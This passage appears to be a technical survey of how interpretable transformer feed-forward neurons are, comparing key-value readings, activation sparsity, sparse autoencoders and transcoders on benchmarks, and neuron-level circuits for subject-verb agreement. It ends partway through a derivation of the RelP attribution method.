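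Finally, a *causal test* should check whether the model uses the units as their descriptions imply. If a neuron supposedly represents French, deleting it should make the model worse at predicting French text and have little effect on other text. It should also harm French prediction more than deleting a randomly chosen neuron that contributes about as much to the residual stream.

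## Reading keys and values in an ordinary transformer

In 2020, Geva and colleagues (published 2021) asked people to read the texts that activate individual neurons, to find out whether trained keys respond to recognisable patterns. They studied a 16-layer ReLU model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia.

### What the keys respond to

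Geva and colleagues drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. They split the training text into sentences and computed each neuron's activation on every *prefix*, meaning a sentence cut off after some word. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and looked for patterns in at least three of them. The student labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

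The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in these layers responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 16 responded to prefixes about television shows that shared no particular wording.

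A test on 1,600 neurons gave similar results without using human judgement. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first word or a random one, but the last word mattered less in the upper layers.

Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5. Of these, 21 end in "press", which means journalists in some prefixes and pushing a button in others. Four prefixes fit a second pattern, about news, and three of those also end in "press". The remaining three prefixes have no label. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes.

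It's hard to say whether this neuron is readable or polysemantic, and the average of 3.6 patterns per key is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sometimes two patterns describe one narrow concept. For example, a neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". Other patterns may be unrelated, which would make the neuron polysemantic by definition. The number of patterns doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is as much evidence of polysemanticity as of readability.

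The 25 strongest prefixes are also a tiny sample of those that activate a neuron. A typical input activates at least 10% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron is active on at least 10% of inputs, or roughly 10 million prefixes in this corpus. If these neurons behave like those in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, their strongest examples make them seem to respond to fewer patterns than they do.

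Only one person annotated each key, so we don't know whether two people would have found the same patterns. There was also no untrained model for comparison. The missing comparison matters most for the lower layers, because Heap and colleagues later showed with SAEs that random networks can also produce features that fire on particular words. MemoryLLM, which introduces a later architecture, raises the more basic objection that the vectors the keys match against are themselves unreadable.

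### Projecting values onto the vocabulary

To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues borrowed the model's own output step. After the last layer, a transformer takes the dot product of the residual stream with an output embedding for each token in its vocabulary, then applies a softmax to get probabilities for the next token. The same operation works on the value of a single neuron:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(v_i E)$$

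where the columns of E are the output embeddings. If a vocabulary had three tokens and their dot products with the value were 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A stronger positive activation would make these probabilities more extreme without changing their order, so the ranking belongs to the neuron and not to any particular input. (A negative activation reverses the order.)

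The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in an early layer as in the last one, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. They tested the method by comparing each value's top token with the token that followed its key's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the agreement rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

That is far above the 0.0004% expected from picking tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of about 270,000, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Words such as "the" follow a large share of prefixes, so a value that promotes one of them will often match by chance. Pairing each key with another neuron's value would have been a better control.

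Individual cases are more convincing. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" followed 92% of those prefixes, including one ending in "owing in large". This neuron looks like a stored rule for predicting the next word. By this test, most neurons do not, since even in the upper layers about 96% or more of the top tokens failed to match.

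### Values that promote concepts

A value could be meaningful even if it doesn't predict the exact next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for concepts among each value's 30 highest-ranked tokens. They sampled 10 values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, and counted a concept only if it covered at least four of these tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", while those for a value in the Wikipedia model included adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

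This time, annotators also read the rankings from a baseline of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, and from the complete outputs of feed-forward layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that they assigned to a concept. For values and layer outputs, this share excludes groups of punctuation and very common words.

| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
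| Single value | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single values are clearly more readable than random vectors, although in GPT-2 most of the values' top tokens belonged to no concept. People also easily found patterns in the random vectors, which is a reason to discount the earlier results on keys somewhat.

Annotators found an average of 1.5 concepts per value in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. Comparing these counts with the 3.6 patterns per key doesn't show that values are more monosemantic, because the annotators read different material and followed different rules for keys and values. Readable values occurred in every layer, including the lower ones where values and keys had almost never agreed. But nobody checked whether a value's concept was related to the texts that activate its key.

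The projection also gives a formula for a neuron's direct effect on the prediction. If a neuron with activation a and value v adds its contribution to the residual stream x, the probability of token w becomes

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(a\, e_w \cdot v)$$

where $e_w$ is the token's output embedding. With a dot product of 0.5 and an activation of 2, the neuron multiplies the token's weight by about 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This formula leaves out layer normalisation and anything that later layers do with the contribution.

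Researchers tested whether the readings were useful by intervening on GPT-2. They picked ten values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3 while the model generated text. On prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten values picked with an automatic toxicity grader reduced the share only to 52.7%, so choosing values by reading them worked better. Forcing ten neurons to be active together shows how they can affect the output, but their effect may differ in normal operation.

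### A layer's output is a sum of many values

Even if every neuron had a clear description, the layer's output might not match any of those descriptions. Suppose two neurons are active and contribute these scores to three possible next words.

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Neuron A favours "cat" and neuron B favours "fox", but together they favour "dog".

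This is the usual situation in the Wikipedia model. Geva and colleagues ran it on 4,000 prefixes from text it had not trained on, and compared each layer's top token with the top tokens of all its values. In every layer, the layer's top token matched none of them in at least about 68% of cases. The remaining cases were often easy, since the token to predict was a very common word in 60% of them and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%.

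The model then adds the layer's output to the residual stream, which usually leaves the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token does change, it rarely becomes the feed-forward layer's top token. More often, it becomes a third token, a compromise between the two.

So a correct description of one neuron is of little use for working out what the layer will predict. We also need to know which of several hundred other neurons are active, how strongly, and what their values contain. The low readability of whole-layer outputs in the 2022 study is consistent with this. This dependence on other neurons is also the clearest reason to want sparser layers, because a sum of ten values is much easier to inspect than a sum of a thousand. But the example above has the same problem with only two active neurons, so sparsity can reduce the problem but not remove it.

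### Neurons that the top examples miss

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons that fire nearly every time one of a set of one to five tokens appears, and almost never otherwise. The tokens in a set are usually variants of the same word. The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors, a small number given that a single layer has over 35,000 neurons.

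One of the token detectors responds to "weather". Its value promotes "patterns" and "conditions", as we would expect from the key-value reading, but it also lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors in the study had values that pointed away from the tokens they detect, apparently to remove the current word from the residual stream and make room for the next one. Someone who reads only a value's highest-ranked tokens would miss this suppression.

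Other neurons respond to position. Some are active only in certain ranges of token positions, regardless of the text, and ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model together cover all possible positions. An annotator who looks for shared words or topics in the top examples could find nothing, or find an accidental pattern. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons don't fit the key-value account, at least if every key is taken to correspond to a textual pattern.

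In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text, though some of these may respond to very rare patterns. Which neurons fire depends heavily on the text. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that in OPT-6.7B about half of all neurons stay unused over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text. If each token activated neurons independently, this would require fewer than 0.5% of them to fire per token. Dead neurons probably account for some of the unused half, and the rest suggests that tokens in the same text tend to reuse the same neurons.

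### How sparse ordinary layers become

Dense ReLU layers can become very sparse without any rule that enforces sparsity. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured this in T5, a language model, and in ViT, an image model they had switched to ReLU. In T5-Base, about half the activations were non-zero before training. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The average for ViT-B/16 after training was 6.3%. The Wikipedia model also uses ReLU but activates 10% to 50% of its neurons, so ReLU alone doesn't determine how sparse a model becomes.

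Dead neurons don't explain the result for T5. In its first layer, every neuron fired at least occasionally on a sample of about 410,000 token positions, and 93.5% fired less than 10% of the time.

Sparse activity is not evidence that neurons represent meaningful concepts. Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with random labels, and separately on images of pure noise. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active, even though the noise images contained no objects to recognise.

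They suggest that the cause lies in how training starts. Take a last layer that computes the sum of $a_j v_j$, with a squared-error loss L and a target y. The gradient for a positive activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = v_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j - y\Big)$$

At the start, the values are random vectors with mean zero, uncorrelated with each other and with the target. On average, every term disappears except the one in which $v_i$ meets itself:

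$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|v_i\|^2\right] > 0$$

Lowering the activation therefore lowers the loss on average. Intuitively, an active neuron with a random value only adds noise, so training begins by reducing its activation. The proof doesn't cover later steps, when the values depend on the data, but in practice activity kept falling for a while before it levelled off.

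Larger models in these experiments had a smaller share of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1% of neurons were active in many middle layers. But when Li and colleagues widened the layers, the *number* of active neurons rose even though the share fell. The number matters more for explaining a particular output, because each active neuron makes a contribution that has to be inspected.

The effect of size may also be weaker than this suggests. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and counted neurons as inactive if removing their contributions raised perplexity by no more than 1%. With more training data, the models approached a level of sparsity that hardly depended on their size. The activation function mattered more. ReLU models became sparser with more data, while SiLU models became less sparse.

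For current SwiGLU models, the closest equivalent to a share of zeros is the share of activations that Szatkowski and colleagues could delete while keeping 99% of benchmark accuracy. The table gives their figures for pretrained models, and its last column is the remaining share multiplied by the layer's width.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share deleted | Neurons left per token |
|---|---|---|---|
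| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | about 2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | about 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | about 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | about 9,500 |

Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity figures as lower bounds, because a method adapted to each layer might delete more. Even so, thousands of neurons per layer is far more than the 83 in T5-Base, and makes it impractical to read a layer's output one neuron at a time.

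### Comparing sparse and dense layers of the same model

None of these annotation studies trained both a sparse and a dense model to compare how interpretable their neurons were. The closest substitute is a comparison between layers of the same model. In OPT, the first half of the layers is sparse and contains many token detectors, while neurons in the second half fire more often. In the Wikipedia model, the number of active neurons falls towards layer 10, about where semantic patterns become more common than shallow ones.

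Both observations are compatible with sparsity making neurons more readable, but layers at different depths also have different functions. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons, whereas later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. If they are right, the shortage of neurons would explain why later layers are both more active and less readable, and forcing fewer neurons to fire there would not fix the shortage.

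## Feed-forward neurons and sparse autoencoders on the same benchmark

Ye and colleagues used the tests in SAEBench to compare several ways of dividing the same layer's activity into units. Keeping the layer fixed avoided the problem of comparing layers at different depths.

Ye and colleagues tested the layer's own neurons, first unmodified and then with a top-10 rule. Their implementation of the rule ranks activations by magnitude. Because they apply the rule after training, it makes the description sparse without changing the model, whose neurons learned to work alongside thousands of others. They compared the neurons with SAEs and transcoders that other researchers had published. As a baseline, they tested the neurons of models with random weights.

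The study covers every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but includes transcoders only for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, while its SAE and transcoder have 16,384 features each. On an average token, roughly 100 SAE features or 89 transcoder features are active, so the top-10 neurons are about ten times sparser than the SAE and nine times sparser than the transcoder.

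The table gives the scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. "Variance" is the share of the variance in the layer's output that the units reproduce. Absorption is the raw score, so lower is better.

| Model and units | Variance | AutoInterp | Probing | Absorption | RAVEL isolation | RAVEL causality | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: neurons | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
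| Gemma: top-10 neurons | 0.160 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Gemma: SAE | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0.170 |
| Gemma: transcoder | 0.637 | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.940 | 0.010 | 0.104 |
| Gemma: random layer | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | – | – | 0.004 |
| Llama: neurons | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Llama: top-10 neurons | 0.238 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.954 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
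| Llama: SAE | 0.594 | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.219 |
| Llama: random layer | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.837 | 0.002 | – | – | 0.053 |

Weighting each activation by the length of the neuron's value hardly changed any of these scores, because the lengths fall within a narrow range.

### How near is "nearly as interpretable"?

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAEs are similarly interpretable, partly because the differences between methods are smaller than the variation they report. For AutoInterp, they report variation of about ±0.27 and describe it as two standard errors. But for scores between 0 and 1, two standard errors can be that large only if the average covers fewer than about 15 values. The figure probably reflects how much individual units differ, so it is a poor measure of how precise the average is.

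Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for a reliable difference in AutoInterp is a better guide. The SAE's lead over plain neurons is well above that threshold, at 0.072 on Gemma and 0.066 on Llama. Its lead over the top-10 neurons is below it, at 0.010 on both models, and could be noise.

The scores also look closer together than they should, because a random layer scores well above zero. On Gemma, plain neurons beat the random layer by 0.031 and the SAE beats it by 0.103, so by this measure the neurons achieve less than a third of the SAE's improvement. On Llama, the leads are 0.095 and 0.161, so the neurons achieve about 59%. "Nearly as interpretable" is therefore hard to defend for plain neurons on Gemma and generous on Llama. It fits the top-10 neurons much better, since they beat the random layer by 0.093 on Gemma and 0.151 on Llama, at least 90% of the SAE's improvement on each.

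But this calculation is somewhat unfair to neurons. The random layer reproduces 100% of its own output, so it must consist of plain neurons, without a top-10 rule or an SAE. Given what Heap and colleagues found with random transformers, an SAE's random baseline could be well above 0.679. Much of the SAE's lead would then come from the SAE itself and not from anything the language model learned. The top-10 neurons have the same problem, because nobody measured a random layer with the top-10 rule.

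It's also unclear how much the explanations contribute to the plain neurons' scores. Ye and colleagues describe a test set of 14 texts, exactly two of which activate the unit. A judge that always answered "silent" would score 0.86 on this set, higher than any method in the table. In the standard SAEBench setup, the same judge would score 0.71, which equals the score of plain neurons on Gemma. The judge's score may be lower for plain neurons, because a dense neuron will also be active on some of the supposedly random texts.

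### What the top-10 rule leaves out

The top-10 rule raises the AutoInterp score by 0.062 on Gemma and 0.056 on Llama, but the ten remaining neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output on Gemma and 24% on Llama. The SAEs are about as readable as these neurons and reproduce 70% of the variance on Gemma and 59% on Llama, though the Gemma SAE uses about ten times as many active units.

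The rule removes a neuron's activations on tokens where at least ten other neurons activate more strongly, but leaves its key and value unchanged. If the neuron then becomes easier to describe, this is probably because the removed activations fitted the description poorly, as weak activations did in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The higher score is therefore evidence that strong activations are easier to explain, not that the neuron has become monosemantic.

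As Ye and colleagues increased K, the number of neurons kept, on Gemma, the AutoInterp score fell and probing accuracy rose. At K = 10, probing is worse than with plain neurons and even slightly worse than with a random layer (0.768 against 0.798 on Gemma, 0.832 against 0.837 on Llama). The deleted activations are hard to describe, but they contain information that a probe can use.

The gain in AutoInterp may not hold for other models. Ye and colleagues tested seven sizes of Pythia, with 2,048 to 20,480 neurons per layer. The top-10 rule raised the score from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest model but changed it by less than 0.01 in the other six. Unlike Gemma's and Llama's layers, Pythia's have no gates. This might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

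Wider layers weren't easier to interpret either. The AutoInterp score of plain neurons fell from 0.727 in the narrowest Pythia model to 0.693 in the widest. This is a weak test of whether extra neurons reduce superposition, because the wider layers belong to larger models, which have probably also learned more features.

### The other SAEBench scores

The SAE scores slightly higher than the neurons on probing in both layers. The random layers already reach 0.798 for Gemma and 0.837 for Llama. The trained neurons score only 0.029 and 0.039 above these baselines, while the SAE scores 0.048 and 0.042 above them. Ye and colleagues describe probing results as comparable or slightly better for neurons, which doesn't match these two layers.

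Absorption is the only test on which neurons do clearly better than the SAEs. Lower scores are better, and the neurons' scores round to zero while the SAEs score 0.087 and 0.097. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that neurons are less redundant. But the random layers score almost as well, so a low score doesn't require useful features. Information about a word's first letter may be spread over so many neurons that no single neuron replaces another in encoding it.

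Ye and colleagues give RAVEL more weight than SCR because its results are more stable. They report its two halves separately, as isolation (leaving other attributes unchanged) and causality (changing the intended one), although their table wrongly marks lower causality as better. Isolation is at least 0.94 for every method, but causality never exceeds 0.012, so the edits almost never work. This may be because they affect only a single layer's output, while the residual stream still contains information that earlier layers added about the city or person. An edit that did nothing would have perfect isolation and zero causality, for an average of 0.5. On Gemma the SAE averages 0.494 and the neurons 0.482. The similar RAVEL scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether neurons or SAE features separate concepts better.

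SAEs have their largest relative advantage on SCR, scoring 0.170 against 0.041 on Gemma, but SCR is also the least trustworthy test here. Besides the problems Chanin found, Ye and colleagues saw scores range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features they removed. On Llama, the random layer scored higher than the trained neurons.

### Human judgements

Ye and colleagues manually checked a sample of 50 units per method from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. One author read the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which method the unit came from. Superficial units responded to surface patterns, such as the word "now" for one neuron or "return" in code for one SAE feature, while conceptual units responded to broader ideas, such as the coast or college degrees. An annotator also studied labelled examples and then guessed which method had produced each unit.

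| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Origin guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 86% |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 28% |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 | 13% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 18% |

Neurons and SAE features performed about equally. Because the samples were small, the difference has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, so a moderate advantage for either could easily go unnoticed. The transcoder had 27 interpretable features, compared with 14 for plain neurons. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it came from superficial features.

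The annotator found no pattern in 70% of the SAE features, even though the SAE's average AutoInterp score was 0.782. Dunefsky and colleagues had judged 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable in a blind comparison. The two studies used different SAEs and raters, and the absolute numbers depend heavily on who is judging and how strictly, so comparisons within one study are safer. But the annotator's comparison used only the strongest examples, so it couldn't reveal a problem with weaker activations, where the AutoInterp results suggest that plain neurons do worst.

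Random guessing among four methods would be right 25% of the time. The annotator recognised plain neurons by their small, highly variable activations, not by what they represented, and top-10 neurons were much harder to identify. Ye and colleagues see this difficulty as evidence that the methods find similar features. The evidence is weak, because transcoder features were also hard to identify even though they were interpretable almost twice as often as SAE features.

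### Do neurons and transcoders contain the same features?

Two methods could have similar scores because they find the same features or because they find different features of similar quality. To distinguish these cases, Ye and colleagues compared the values of Gemma's neurons with those of its transcoder features. For each neuron, they found the transcoder feature with the highest cosine similarity, and then they found the closest neuron for each transcoder feature.

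They checked ten pairs by hand in each similarity interval of 0.1. Pairs below 0.3 almost never had the same meaning, while more than 60% of those above 0.9 did. They therefore counted pairs above 0.9 as aligned and pairs below 0.3 as unaligned. By this standard, 5.7% of the neurons (527) and 3.2% of the transcoder features were aligned, while 41% of the neurons and 66% of the features were unaligned.

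An "unaligned" neuron can still be related to its best match. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random vectors would usually have a similarity of only about 0.08, so a similarity of 0.25 is well above chance. More than half of the neurons fell between the two thresholds.

In a manual check of 50 units per group, 23 of the aligned neurons were interpretable, compared with 9 of the unaligned ones. The transcoder apparently reproduces the more interpretable neurons and leaves out or recombines many of the others. Of the unaligned transcoder features, 20 were interpretable, including 14 conceptual ones. However, the published counts for this group add up to 43 instead of 50.

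Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unaligned features. The optimistic one is that the transcoder splits polysemantic neurons into simpler features, perhaps with some absorption as a side effect. The pessimistic one is that the transcoder creates features that the original layer doesn't have. The findings of Heap and colleagues make the pessimistic explanation plausible. Ye and colleagues say they can't tell from their analysis which explanation is correct.

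### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined the same question with 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treat each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. When a gated neuron is strongly active, x·g is usually large and positive, so the activation is approximately

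$$a \approx (x \cdot g)(x \cdot u)$$

and the direction in which x has to move to increase it is

$$\nabla_x a \approx (x \cdot u)\,g + (x \cdot g)\,u$$

If the two matches are about equal in size, the direction that strengthens the activation is close to u + g when the activation is positive and close to g − u when it is negative. The neuron therefore has two different keys, and its value points in opposite directions in the two cases.

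The earlier method of Ye and colleagues would miss a transcoder feature that copied the negative side of a neuron. They counted only positive values as activity and searched for the highest cosine similarity, not the largest in magnitude, whereas such a feature would have a similarity near −1 with the neuron's value vector.

Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a *neuron feature* if its key and value both have a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, only 7.2% of the features in one transcoder passed the 0.7 threshold, but they produced 53% of all feature activations. Across the 13 transcoders, neuron features produced between 14% and 59% of the activations in the later half. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as the others on average, so counting features, as Ye and colleagues did, shows much less overlap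 than counting activations.

Most neurons also matched a feature. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 56% of the neurons matched the value of some feature at a similarity of 0.9 or more when the transcoder had about 32,000 features, and 86% did when it had about 256,000. Ye and colleagues ignored negative matches and used an older model, a layer exactly halfway through it and a smaller transcoder, so it's not clear how much each factor contributes to their figure of 5.7%.

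Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for the pessimistic explanation of the features that match no neuron. They compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real layer, which describe how each output coordinate responds to small changes in the input. In layer 22, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the remaining features alone. This test may favour neuron features, because the real layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. It also covers only very small changes to the input.

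They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features and a top-K rule, about 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The rest of the dictionary depended largely on the seed. Most of the published transcoders in the study are JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a threshold for each feature. With this design and 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the remaining recurring features, at least 54,000, which matched no neuron. Their recurrence shows that they aren't arbitrary products of the seed, but it doesn't prove that the model uses them, since both runs could pick up the same regularity in the text.

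SAEs also overlap with neurons, but less. In an SAE trained on the output of layer 22, 4.4% of the features resembled a neuron's value at a looser threshold of 0.5, and these features accounted for 19% of the activity.

Some evidence also supports the optimistic explanation. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, none specific to the colour. Transcoder features each combined two to four neurons, and some were monosemantic features for "red". This is a single case, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call preliminary.

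Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test on 1,500 pairs of words such as "social security". For each pair, they selected the unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. The text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for Gemma's transcoder and in none for its neurons. However, probes on just eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, and on the 113 ordinary probing tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in all eight models. On the word-pair test, a transcoder trained for Qwen 3 4B scored only 21.7%, and a version with a plainer training objective scored 2.6%.

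Weaker activations account for much of the remaining gap in readability. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts from each of two units and asked it which unit a further text belonged to. When they used only the texts with the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart than transcoder features. This fits the effect of the top-10 rule on AutoInterp.

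They also found that reconstruction error can exaggerate how much of a model's behaviour top-K neurons leave out. Replacing the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 4B with their top-K neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs worse than always predicting the average output. But after one linear map per layer was trained to correct this, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was still higher. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because the linear maps were trained directly for accurate predictions while the transcoders were used as published. Still, the fact that ten neurons reproduce 16% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B doesn't mean they provide 16% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions.

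For future comparisons, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also argues that new dictionary-learning methods should be compared with neurons. Judged by the 64-neuron recommendation, neither of Ye and colleagues' baselines was ideal. Plain neurons include all the weak activations that are hardest to explain, and the top-10 rule probably discards more of the layer's output than necessary.

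## Tracing model behaviour through individual neurons

A particular behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", could depend on only a few neurons even if thousands are active in a layer at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann looked for small circuits of neurons in ordinary dense models, though finding such a circuit doesn't show that its neurons are interpretable.

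### The agreement task

Arora and colleagues used a subject-verb agreement test that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The model reads the start of a sentence and must predict a verb that agrees with the subject. Each sentence has a partner in which that subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The sentences follow four templates.

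| Template | Sentence start | Correct verb | Partner's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the partner's verb, before the softmax. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs to search for a circuit and 40 others to test it.

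Arora and colleagues treated the same neuron at two token positions as two candidates. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so a five-word sentence has about 2.3 million candidates. They scored each candidate by its influence on m, kept the k highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaced the other activations with their averages over the dataset. They then varied k to see how large the circuit had to be. This greedy selection ignores how neurons work together. If two neurons carry the same information, the method may keep both when one would be enough, so a smaller but equally faithful circuit may exist.

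Replacing activations with their averages removes only what differs between sentences. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on every sentence, its average is also 2 and ablating it changes nothing. The resulting circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not how it predicts that a verb should come next. This helps explain why circuits can be small even though Szatkowski and colleagues found that models need thousands of neurons per layer to keep their benchmark accuracy.

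### Hidden activations and output coordinates

Marks and colleagues had already compared neurons with SAE features on this task, in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it required about 1,500 neurons. This seemed to show that neurons are a poor basis for circuits, but Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. For feed-forward layers, they used the coordinates of the output rather than the hidden activations.

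Coordinate c of the output is

$$FF(x)_c = \sum_i a_i v_{i,c}$$

so it mixes contributions from every active neuron. Each neuron in turn usually affects many coordinates. Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects and has the value (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its activation is a single number, but a circuit built from output coordinates needs all four coordinates to include its full effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates. They belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to have a distinct function.

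When Arora and colleagues used hidden activations instead of output coordinates, the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. The hidden activations had more extreme scores, so the top few accounted for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring hidden activations were also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

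### Integrated gradients and RelP

The most direct way to score a neuron is to change its activation and run the model again, but scoring every neuron this way would take millions of runs per sentence. A backward pass takes much less computation because it gives the gradient of m with respect to every activation at once. The simplest estimate of a neuron's score is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

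That estimate can be badly wrong if the effect isn't linear. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), and the activation a is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. Changing a from 0 to 3 raises m from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the gradient at a = 3 is 1, which gives an estimate of 3 × 1 = 3.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over n steps between the partner's activation a′ and the original activation a:

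$$\mathrm{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{i}{n}(a - a')}$$

With ten steps in the example, the gradient is 1 at seven steps and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, close to the true effect. However, the method needs a backward pass for each step and can be noisy in deep networks.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed it in *RelP* (2025), at about the same time as Arora and colleagues. RelP runs the model normally, then treats the nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. For example, SiLU(t) equals t multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and RelP holds the second factor at the value it had on that input. It also holds fixed the attention weights and the number that each normalisation layer divides by.

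A gated neuron needs one more correction because it multiplies two matches. With SiLU's second factor fixed at s, the activation is

$$a = s\,(x \cdot g)(x \cdot u)$$

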